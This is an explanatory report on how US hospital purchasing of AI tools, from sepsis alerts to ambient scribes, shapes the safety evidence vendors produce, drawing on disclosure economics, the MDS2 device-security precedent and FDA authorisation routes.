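# How hospital procurement shapes the safety evidence that AI developers produce

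## What hospitals buy and what counts as evidence that it is safe

Hospital procurement is how a hospital specifies, compares, buys and contracts for products. Hospitals now routinely buy software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, score patients for risk, draft clinical notes or answer questions. The developer is the firm that builds the AI model or system, and the vendor is the firm that sells the product to the hospital. One firm may be both, or the vendor may build its product on another firm's model.

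Before buying a product, a hospital needs to know whether it could harm patients. Safety evidence is anything that helps answer that question, including test results, studies, risk analyses and monitoring records. Developers hold most of it. A hospital sees what regulators and researchers publish and what the vendor provides on request. These requests can also lead to new evidence, because a vendor that keeps losing sales because it lacks a study has a reason to run one. The evidence a hospital can reasonably request depends on what it is buying.

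### Four kinds of product

Some AI is legally a medical device, depending largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that the developer states for it. Software that looks for a stroke on a brain scan is a typical example. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such products and lists those it has authorised for sale on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), 1,039 of the just over 1,300 products on the list after a December update were radiology tools.

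Predictive AI inside the electronic health record uses data the hospital already has. It reads the charts, orders and results that staff keep in the record software and returns a risk score or a classification. For example, a sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, the largest American record vendor, trains such models on data from a small number of hospitals. It then offers them to its other customers, either unchanged or adjusted to local data (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

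Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. They run on language models, as do tools that draft discharge summaries or replies to patients' messages. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes some odd mistakes by Epic's scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, and in one draft it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), a purchasing manual from an American industry coalition, lists ambient listening as "non-FDA regulated". A buyer who accepts that label should not expect the product to come with evidence that a regulator has reviewed.

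General chat assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, have no specific clinical task. A hospital may license one for its staff, but doctors also use them on their own initiative. In the survey covered by *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), physicians' use of AI surged in 2026, and many used it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy. The Council's guide leaves it to acceptable-use policies to govern tools that individuals use only for their own productivity. An assistant can therefore influence care without anyone at the hospital having asked its vendor anything.

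The boundaries between these products are not firm. The Council's sample inventory lists sepsis models under clinical care devices, next to ventilators, but that category does not determine whether a given sepsis model is legally a device.

### Who supplies them

The newest national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey that ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. It found that 81% of hospitals used some AI and that, for the first time, more of them used generative AI, which produces new text or other content, than predictive AI.

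| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all hospitals using it | 69% | 77% |
| Share of users with tools from their record vendor | 74% | 61% |
| Share of users with tools from a third-party developer | 68% | 85% |
| Share of users with tools they developed themselves | 55% | 29% |

The supplier shares overlap because one hospital can use all three sources. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for example by writing its own prompts. The generative column combines scribes with chat assistants, because the survey question gave both ChatGPT and a scribe, Nuance DAX Copilot, as examples. Scribes account for much of that column, since 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations, the most common use. Predicting inpatients' risks came next at 70%, and 55% used AI to help interpret images.

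Hospitals get AI from different suppliers depending on the task. Among hospitals using AI on medical images, 73% relied only on sources other than their record vendor, while 77% of those using it to draft patient portal messages relied on the record vendor alone. This affects how much pressure a hospital can put on a supplier for better evidence. A hospital can turn down one scribe company and try another, but few will replace their record system to get better evidence about a sepsis alert.

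Earlier surveys show a trend only for AI built into the electronic health record. The share of hospitals using generative AI of this kind rose from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025. The share using predictive AI of this kind rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The 57% that Richwine and colleagues report for 2025 does not show that use fell, because Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know" from their denominator.

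### The steps of a purchase

In a careful purchase, a hospital identifies its need, does a legal check, questions vendors, compares the options, runs a local test, signs a contract and then monitors the product. The Council's guide assigns most of this work to named roles, which makes it useful for seeing who does what, though hospitals vary and in small ones one person will fill several roles.

When a hospital wants a sepsis alert, the business owner, usually the head of the service that will use the tool, writes down the problem and considers whether something other than AI would solve it. The chief information officer and the chief information security officer are accountable for that decision. The business owner and the security team then grade the product by the harm a failure could cause, and the grade determines how much questioning follows. Email autocomplete is low impact, decision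 support that leaves the final call to a clinician is medium, AI-driven triage is high, and a system that diagnoses without a physician's review is critical.

The legal check is whether the product is a medical device and, if so, has the required authorisation. The guide includes this check in both the grading and the vendor review, so security and compliance staff are mainly responsible for it, with lawyers advising.

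The same staff ask vendors where the training data came from, how the developer looked for bias, what validation studies exist, and which earlier failures the vendor knows of. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer are accountable for assessing the model itself. Clinical leaders and, "if available", data scientists are only consulted, although they are best placed to tell a good validation study from a bad one. A cybersecurity group wrote the guide, which may explain this division of responsibility.

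Security and compliance staff turn the answers into a scorecard for the comparison and recommend approval, conditional approval or rejection. Under the guide's model policy, the relevant department leaders or committees then approve the tool for its intended use.

In the local test, IT staff and the business owner run the product in a test environment, and the business owner is responsible for whether it works on the hospital's own patients. The guide puts this step after the contract is signed, when the hospital has less bargaining power. A pilot agreement avoids this problem, and the guide's sample contract terms separate pilot use from full deployment.

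Lawyers and procurement staff negotiate the contract, and the general counsel is accountable for it. The privacy officer handles the agreement on patient data. After launch, the business owner monitors performance, with help from analysts if the hospital has any. The chief procurement officer is accountable for the vendor's performance, and security and compliance staff reassess the product every year or at renewal.

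In practice, responsibility for AI overlaps more than the guide's grid suggests. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, among hospitals using predictive AI, 66% held a dedicated AI committee accountable for evaluating it, 60% department leaders and 41% IT staff; three quarters named more than one body. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a large British teaching hospital where a board of radiologists, radiographers, scientists, managers and IT staff works alongside a patient group. Doctors outside such bodies may know little about their work. In a physician survey cited by Healthcare Dive, only 8% said that their organisation's decision process on AI was clear and that they understood its policies.

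Some AI enters hospitals without going through the process. The Council warns that devices have gained AI through firmware updates, and that new AI features have been switched on in record systems, without triggering any AI-specific review.

### Measures of accuracy

Most evidence about image-reading and predictive tools consists of a few numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It affects nurses most directly because it determines what share of alarms are false. In one University of Michigan study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and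 about seven in eight of its alarms were false.

These numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Patel and colleagues describe two studies of Epic's end-of-life index at the same threshold. Among patients with metastatic cancer, nearly a quarter of whom died, the positive predictive value was 38% and the specificity was 70%. Among older adults in general, fewer than 3% of whom died, the positive predictive value was 22%, even though the specificity was 98%. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's figure without knowing the threshold and which patients the tool was tested on. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, refers purchasers to the FDA labelling for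 details of the population but cautions that they may not be readily available.

Researchers compare models without fixing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

None of this fits a scribe, whose notes have no single correct version, so evaluators count the errors in them instead. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for wrong inclusions, omissions, hallucinations (content the model made up) and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening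 scribe technology* describes a trial at an Australian hospital that also measured how much of the scribe's output clinicians accepted unchanged, which averaged 58%. Acceptance is a limited measure of accuracy, since a clinician may leave a draft alone because it is right or because they have no time to edit it.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A vendor statement is a claim made without a supporting study, in a brochure, a sales call or a questionnaire answer. Buyers can use it to decide what to ask next, but for little else.

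In an internal test, the developer evaluates its model on data it has chosen, often from the hospitals that helped build the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on data from three sites, in a brief that requires institutional access. Even when reported honestly, such figures can overstate how well a model will perform at other hospitals, because the model may fit its development data too closely or the patients there may be different.

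External validation tests a model on data from places or periods not used to build it. When Patel and colleagues pooled three external studies of the sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 patients, the AUROC was 0.65, well below Epic's range. The end-of-life index's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but Epic's deterioration index scored 0.79 externally, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. Buyers should also check which version a study tested, because nearly all the published studies concern first versions. Patel and colleagues knew of only one external study of the newer, locally adjustable models.

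Local validation repeats the evaluation on the purchasing hospital's own patients, data and workflow. This is useful because average results can hide large differences between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently first, scoring patients without showing staff the scores. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI tell surveyors they have checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on their own data. A local test can still mislead if the hospital sees too few cases, so it supplements external studies rather than replacing them.

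A trial with patient outcomes tests whether patients do better when clinicians have the tool. Even an accurate tool may not help patients, because staff may ignore a correct alert or may already have acted. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) rates evidence on a six-level scale, from technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, through effects on the radiologist's diagnosis and on treatment, to patient outcomes and finally costs to society. It covers 173 radiology products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. By March 2023, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31% had evidence of anything beyond feasibility and accuracy. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. Stronger studies have appeared since, notably MASAI and PRAIM in breast screening, but Antonissen and colleagues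 found few like them in other fields.

Scribes rank lower on this scale than their popularity suggests. Most studies measure time saved, and *Beyond Time Saved* describes the research on workload as generally low in methodological quality. For safety, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians auditing their own notes, and it states that proprietary models make independent validation difficult.

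Monitoring in use means tracking errors, alarms and harms for as long as the hospital runs the product. It comes last in the ranking because it covers the hospital's own patients and the version now running, which may differ from the version that was studied. Unlike a controlled trial, it has no comparison group, so it cannot easily show that the tool helps, but it can show that a model that passed every earlier test has begun to miss cases.

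## Why a purchase requirement changes what a developer tests

A vendor usually knows more about its product than the hospital does, and learning more costs money. If hospitals require a study, whether the vendor runs it depends on the cost of the study, the value of the sales, and whether a cheaper document would satisfy the same buyers. Economists worked out most of this reasoning for other goods decades before hospitals bought AI.

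### Hidden quality and silent sellers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that trade can collapse when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In its example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every sale could leave both better off. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2 and a buyer will pay at most 3p/4. Since this is less than p at every price, nobody trades.

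Hospitals do buy AI, so their market has not collapsed like this, but a milder part of Akerlof's argument fits it. When buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. If hospitals assume that all scribes are about equally accurate, a company that halves its scribe's rate of invented content gains little unless it can prove the difference.

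Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that sellers will offer proof of quality without being required to. Suppose a seller of boxed apples may leave the number of apples off the label but may not lie about it. A buyer who sees no number should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Even a monopolist therefore does best to tell buyers everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide but not falsify them.

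The theory that sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of their products rests on eight assumptions, which Dranove and Jin (2010) list in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Several of them fail in hospital purchasing. If they all held, hospitals could wait for vendors to come forward with evidence. The vendor with the best sepsis study would show it, the next best would follow, and only the worst would keep quiet.

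The most serious problem is that a vendor does not know how its model will perform at an outside hospital if it has never tested the model at one. When a vendor reports no results, it may simply not have run a study. This lets a vendor that disliked its results withhold them and appear never to have run a study.

Disclosure also costs money, so in theory only sellers whose quality is above some threshold will disclose. American health insurers faced this choice in the 1990s, when an independent body began to accredit health maintenance organisations, plans that limit which doctors a patient may see. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* reports that a plan paid a $10,000 fee and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 on preparation. By the end of 1998 only 36% of plans had applied, but they covered 69% of patients, which suggests that large plans could more easily afford the cost. Plans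 in more competitive markets were less likely to seek accreditation, so competition alone may not lead AI vendors to disclose evidence.

Buyers have to be suspicious of silence even when sellers know their quality and can disclose it for free. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people are, using a laboratory game of 45 rounds in which players changed partners and roles. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. That player earned more when the partner guessed high, while the partner earned more by guessing correctly. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should report it, and silence should lead to a guess of 1. But players stayed silent more often than that, and most partners then guessed too high. Guesses improved, and more players reported, once partners learned how often players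 with each number had stayed silent. Procurement staff may be warier than these players, but their task is much harder because they seldom have any record of which vendors stayed silent and how good those vendors' products turned out to be.

Buyers have limited time as well. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. An AI vendor with results from ten hospitals can likewise present only the best two.

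Finally, Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which requiring firms to disclose one aspect of quality leads them to invest in that aspect and neglect others. A hospital that asks only for an AUROC gives vendors a reason to raise the AUROC but not to count false alarms.

Purchase requirements can help with these failures, but their effect depends on how they are worded. A seller that must disclose whatever it finds may decide to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. Similarly, if a hospital asks vendors to send any external validation they have, a vendor with a poor result is worse off than one that never tested. The hospital can remove this advantage of not testing by refusing to buy without external validation at two named kinds of hospital.

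### What a study is worth to the vendor

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor is considering an external validation study that would cost $300,000. It makes 40 bids a year, wins a quarter of them and earns $150,000 from each win. Let r be the share of buyers who require the study. The other buyers purchase at the same rate with or without it, so they drop out of the comparison. The yearly earnings that depend on the study, V, are:

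V = 40 × r × ¼ × $150,000 = $1,500,000 × r

The study pays only if V is greater than $300,000, so r must be greater than 20%. If only one buyer in ten requires the study, the vendor earns more by giving up those sales.

Now suppose that the vendor could instead spend $2,000 on a written assurance, such as a page stating that it has validated the model rigorously. If 30% of buyers require evidence, V is $450,000, and the two choices compare as follows:

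Study: $450,000 − $300,000 = $150,000

Assurance that every buyer accepts: $450,000 − $2,000 = $448,000

The study is profitable, but the page is about three times as profitable. To change the vendor's choice, buyers have to reject unsupported assurances. Let d be the share of requiring buyers who do so. The vendor prefers the study when:

$450,000 − $300,000 > (1 − d) × $450,000 − $2,000

d > $298,000 ÷ $450,000 ≈ 66%

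About two in three of these buyers must therefore recognize the page's shortcomings and reject it. The necessary share falls as more buyers require evidence, because a larger V makes each rejection more expensive.

| Share of buyers requiring evidence | Earnings at stake (V) | Net gain from study | Net gain from assurance nobody rejects | Rejection rate at which the study becomes the better choice |
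|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | −$150,000 | $148,000 | None |
| 20% | $300,000 | $0 | $298,000 | 99% |
| 30% | $450,000 | $150,000 | $448,000 | 66% |
| 60% | $900,000 | $600,000 | $898,000 | 33% |
| 100% | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,498,000 | 20% |

The example assumes that the study turns out well. If the vendor expects only a 50% chance of a good result, and a bad result wins no sales, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. Vendors therefore have less reason to test a model the more they doubt it. A study that supports two years of bids halves the threshold from 20% to 10%, but a vendor that replaces its model every year cannot count on this reduction if buyers insist on evidence about the current version.

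### Shared requirements and bargaining power

In the example, 30% of buyers means 12 hospitals. Suppose they form three groups of four, and each group wants a different $300,000 study. Each study would protect only $150,000 of earnings, so the vendor runs none of them. It will still fill in 12 questionnaires at $2,000 each, because the $24,000 total is small compared with a chance at $450,000. All 12 hospitals may want a test, but they receive only completed questionnaires. If they agreed on one study, the vendor could run it at a profit.

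Small vendors find it harder to recover a fixed cost. A vendor with the same success rate but only 10 bids a year has at most $375,000 at stake, so the study would pay for itself only if at least 80% of its buyers required it. *Security Resilience Program and Medical Devices* (Bruemmer, 2022), a presentation by a security manager at Mayo Clinic, estimates that about 80% of medical device vendors have fewer than 50 employees. A strict requirement could remove some small vendors from the market regardless of the quality of their products, unless hospitals share the cost by lending data or staff.

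Most buyers are small too. Bruemmer puts about 70% of healthcare providers at under 200 beds, and few of these could change a vendor's plans alone. Mayo Clinic is large enough to try, and Bruemmer describes its policy of requiring vendors to change their standard product so that other customers also get the improvement. Those customers pay nothing for it, which is good for their patients but also gives each hospital a reason to wait for another to demand changes.

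Hospitals can pool their demands by using the same contract terms. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Medical Device Cybersecurity Model Contract Language Template* (2022), Mayo Clinic, Siemens Healthineers (a manufacturer) and Premier (a group purchasing company) led two years of work on common terms. They wanted to make contracting cheaper, simpler and faster. The council's *Health Sector Publishes Updated Cybersecurity Model Contract* (2025) introduced a second version, which reflects feedback and new regulation.

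Pooling has risks too. Akerlof warned that the institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality tend to concentrate power. Whoever drafts a common requirement decides what vendors can leave untested, and vendors often help with the drafting. Hospitals could have an outside laboratory do the checking, but one that depends on vendors for business has a reason to be lenient. Dranove and Jin mention vehicle inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for leniency attracts customers.

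The calculations so far assume that every hospital requiring a study will refuse to buy without one. If only a share w of them would refuse, the study pays for itself only when r × w is greater than 20%. If 30% of buyers require a study, more than two thirds of those buyers would have to refuse.

For a dominant record vendor, w may be close to zero, since few hospitals would change record systems over a sepsis alert. The vendor can therefore refuse to run a study and still keep the customer, though this is inferred from the cost of switching rather than from any documented refusal. The vendor could spread the cost of the study over hundreds of hospitals, but it lacks a reason to spend the money. A hospital can still switch off the alert or buy one elsewhere, but the vendor would lose only what it earns from the alert, which may be nothing if the alert comes bundled with the record system.

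### A precedent in device cybersecurity

Hospitals questioned device makers about cybersecurity for almost two decades before Congress passed a law on it. That period gives at least a rough indication of what buyers' questions achieved without a specific law to back them.

The questions originated in a law that applied to the hospitals, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which required them to protect patient data, including data on medical devices. Lyder recounts in a trade magazine for equipment technicians that hospitals at first contacted each manufacturer separately, which was tedious and inefficient. In 2004 the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a health technology association, brought together manufacturers, regulators, healthcare providers and outside experts. They drafted the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical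 Device Security, or MDS2.

Buyers and sellers both shaped the form. According to NEMA's *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (2008), the form was adapted from a survey by the American College of Clinical Engineering, a professional society, and ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical products. NEMA, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, is a trade body for the companies that fill in the form. The document gives two reasons for a standard version: manufacturers can answer many requests quickly, and hospitals can review the answers more easily.

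Large manufacturers adopted the MDS2 at once. AuntMinnie's *HIMSS releases device disclosure statement* (2004), a radiology news report from the month after the first version, named GE Healthcare and Philips as already using it for new and older devices. Manufacturers began to state what patient data a device stores or transmits, how it does so and which security features it has. The 2008 edition has 19 numbered questions, most of which take a yes, a no or "not applicable". The 2019 edition has 240 questions on 23 security capabilities, according to TechNation. They include whether a device installs updates automatically and whether the manufacturer tells customers when it has approved an update. A manufacturer can give the same completed form to every customer. Pacific University asks its clinics for the MDS2 when they buy a device, and its *Purchasing a Biomedical Device or Instrument*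 notes that the vendor may already have filled one in.

A manufacturer can answer most such questions from its design documents, without running a new test. Neither HIMSS nor NEMA checks the answers, and the 2008 edition warns hospitals not to base a purchase on the form alone. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* acknowledges that the form makes security more transparent but notes that true-or-false answers omit details that can reveal weaknesses. For example, a manufacturer can truthfully report that a device encrypts its stored data even if the encryption is poorly implemented.

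Mayo Clinic asked vendors that work with it to test their products as well as answer questions, and its *Vulnerability Assessments* sets out how. Two specialists spend two weeks attacking the device and a third week writing up what they found. They have administrator passwords and access to the device's files, because Mayo assumes that an attacker would be well funded and could get both. Mayo based the method on its own tests of several dozen systems. The MDS2 resembles the $2,000 assurance in the worked example, though it is honest and useful, and Mayo's assessment resembles the study.

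Congress imposed the statutory duty in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that seeks authorisation for a new device with software and an internet connection must now give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

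This statute came after the disclosures that began in 2004, so it did not cause them. They probably resulted from the form and from hospitals asking for it. HIPAA contributed by giving every American hospital the same reason to ask at the same time, which solved the problem of fragmented demand. Pressure from large buyers probably helped as well. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* describes manufacturers such as Philips, Siemens and Becton Dickinson adopting disclosure requirements like those Mayo had begun to set, but it is an opinion article and does not test whether Mayo's demands were the cause.

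There is much less reason to think the form made devices safer. NEMA wrote in 2008 that manufacturers were generally building security features into new products in response to providers' needs, but NEMA is a trade body describing its own members. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article for the staff who run heart-lung machines, attributes wide differences in compliance between devices to the earlier voluntary approach. It says current regulation presses manufacturers to secure new devices that earlier rules had not covered. The FDA also issued cybersecurity guidance from 2014 onwards, which makes the effect of hospitals' questions even harder to isolate. Those questions did cover older devices already in use, while the statute applies to new applications.

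### How much of this is known for AI

There is little causal evidence on whether purchase requirements change what AI developers test. Nobody appears to have compared the tests that developers ran before and after large buyers began to require them, or the tests of vendors with strict and lenient customers. Surveys record what hospitals say they check, and research on completed vendor disclosures can show what vendors write when asked, but neither can show that a vendor ran a study because a hospital would otherwise have bought something else. Antonissen and colleagues found that the number of published studies of radiology products has grown, but regulation, academic interest or competition could also explain that growth.

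Manufacturers still volunteer limited information about the AI in their devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that most do not say publicly which machine-learning technique a device uses. A hospital may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, so this finding does not show how much a buyer can obtain.

The cybersecurity precedent is stronger evidence that purchase requirements lead to disclosure than that they lead to new tests. Manufacturers already knew most of what the MDS2 covered, and writing it down took little work. An external validation study takes months, requires another hospital's data, and may produce a result the vendor does not want. To test whether purchase requirements lead to such studies, researchers would need several large buyers to adopt the same requirement on a known date. They could then count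 the studies that vendors ran before and after that date, and compare vendors that sell to those buyers with vendors that do not.

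## Checking what United States rules have already made the developer produce

A hospital can obtain some safety evidence without bargaining, because federal rules have already made the developer produce it. Two agencies matter most. The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, sets the rules for certifying electronic health record software. A product may fall under one agency, both or neither, so the buyer first has to find out whether it is a medical device.

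### Whether the product is a medical device

Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. Two law firms go through the conditions in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software must meet all four:

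1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends what to do.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

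The first condition decides most imaging cases. A tool that looks for a stroke on a brain scan is a device because it analyses an image. The fourth condition is harder to apply to machine learning, because a clinician cannot easily check how a model weighed a hundred inputs. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that developers describe the algorithm's logic, its data and the results of validation studies in plain language. A vendor that claims the exemption should be able to provide this description, although the FDA will probably not have checked it.

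The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. The old version treated software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as failing the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That means the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, even though the product may still legally be a device. Arnold & Porter note that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies, and may never have to defend that judgement.

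AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by another law firm, illustrates the exemption with heart-risk software. Software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results, can qualify. If the developer adds unvalidated inputs, or has the software predict an imminent event, the product is a device. A hospital comparing two heart-risk tools that look alike on screen could therefore find an FDA file for only one.

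A sepsis alert seems closer to the second kind of tool, since it warns of a danger that may be only hours away. The company Prenosis sought FDA authorisation for its Sepsis ImmunoScore and received it in 2024. But many decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary for health systems. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a product's clinical importance whether the FDA has reviewed it.

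Opinions differ on whether the FDA drew the line in the right place. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so discouraged useful software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without seeking public comment. They add that the new text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

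On January 7 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance had divided the evaluation into three parts: whether the software's output is linked to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its input correctly, and whether the output serves its purpose in real patients. Hospitals can still ask vendors about all three but can no longer cite current FDA guidance when they do.

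Ambient scribes usually stay outside the device rules because they document care rather than recommend it. If a vendor adds suggested diagnoses or orders to its scribe, the hospital should repeat the legal check. The hospital can look up any authorised device by its FDA number. A vendor without an FDA number should state in writing which exemption or enforcement policy it relies on, and why.

### What the three FDA routes require

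Some low-risk devices need no FDA review before sale. Other devices reach the market mainly by three routes, which demand different evidence.

| Route | Typical device | What the developer must show | Main public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate | 510(k) summary |
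| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given certain controls | Decision summary and classification order |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies | Summary of safety and effectiveness data |

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to a predicate. The device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the developer needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. These data may come from bench tests or stored scans, and the FDA does not always ask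 for a clinical study.

Clearance is therefore a comparison with an older product. Suppose the predicate found 85% of the strokes in its test set and a new tool finds 86% in a different one. The FDA may reasonably conclude the two are equivalent. The hospital still does not know which tool is better, because one test set may have contained harder cases. Neither figure shows whether patients receive treatment sooner. The predicate may also have entered the market by comparison with an earlier device, so there can be a long chain of clearances without a trial of patient outcomes.

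Vendors sometimes blur the distinction between clearance and approval in their marketing. Under FDA regulations, suggesting that a 510(k) clearance is official approval of the device is misbranding. If a brochure calls a cleared product "FDA approved", the buyer has reason to read the brochure's other claims carefully.

The De Novo route can produce a better file, because the FDA has to decide what evidence a new type of device should need. The agency authorised Viz.ai's stroke-alert software this way in 2018 and created a category for software that flags urgent scans. Later products can use the 510(k) route, but they must also meet the category's special controls. These require the developer to specify its test protocol in advance, describe the test data and report how the software performs on its own. The label must state the intended patients and users and the software's limitations. A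 hospital can look up these controls in federal regulations and ask the developer for the test report they require.

Premarket approval requires the most evidence, but few AI products go through it. Whichever route a developer used, the FDA's decision covers only the product's intended use. For example, clearance for software to move suspicious scans up a radiologist's worklist does not show that the software can diagnose. A hospital that uses it to rule out strokes is relying on evidence that the FDA never reviewed for that purpose.

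### Changes after authorisation

Retraining an AI model can improve it but may also make it perform worse for some patients. Under the ordinary 510(k) rules, the developer assesses whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the developer submits a new 510(k); otherwise, it records its reasoning and releases the update.

Since December 2022 the law has also let the FDA authorise certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the FDA recommended that the plan describe the intended modifications, set out how the developer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

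For example, the developer of a fracture detector might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners. It could commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed test set does not fall, either overall or for patients over 80. The plan does not cover a release that fails this condition, or a change outside the description, such as using the detector to look for tumours.

Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the test method beforehand, so a hospital may be running a version whose test results the agency has never seen. The plan makes the developer do more testing, but the results do not automatically become public. A buyer should therefore find out whether the product has a plan, which changes the developer has made under it and how each new version performed.

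In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design through use. It recommended that developers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant subgroups with a measure of uncertainty, and explain how they would monitor the device. It also included an example model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, data and performance, which developers could use in public summaries.

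The FDA had not finalised this draft by the start of 2026, and a hospital should check its current status before citing it. Final FDA guidance generally does not bind developers either, but it would give them a firmer indication of what reviewers expect, and most developers have reason to meet those expectations when they want a quick decision. A hospital can use the draft now as a list of what a well-prepared developer should have on file.

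### What the public summaries leave out

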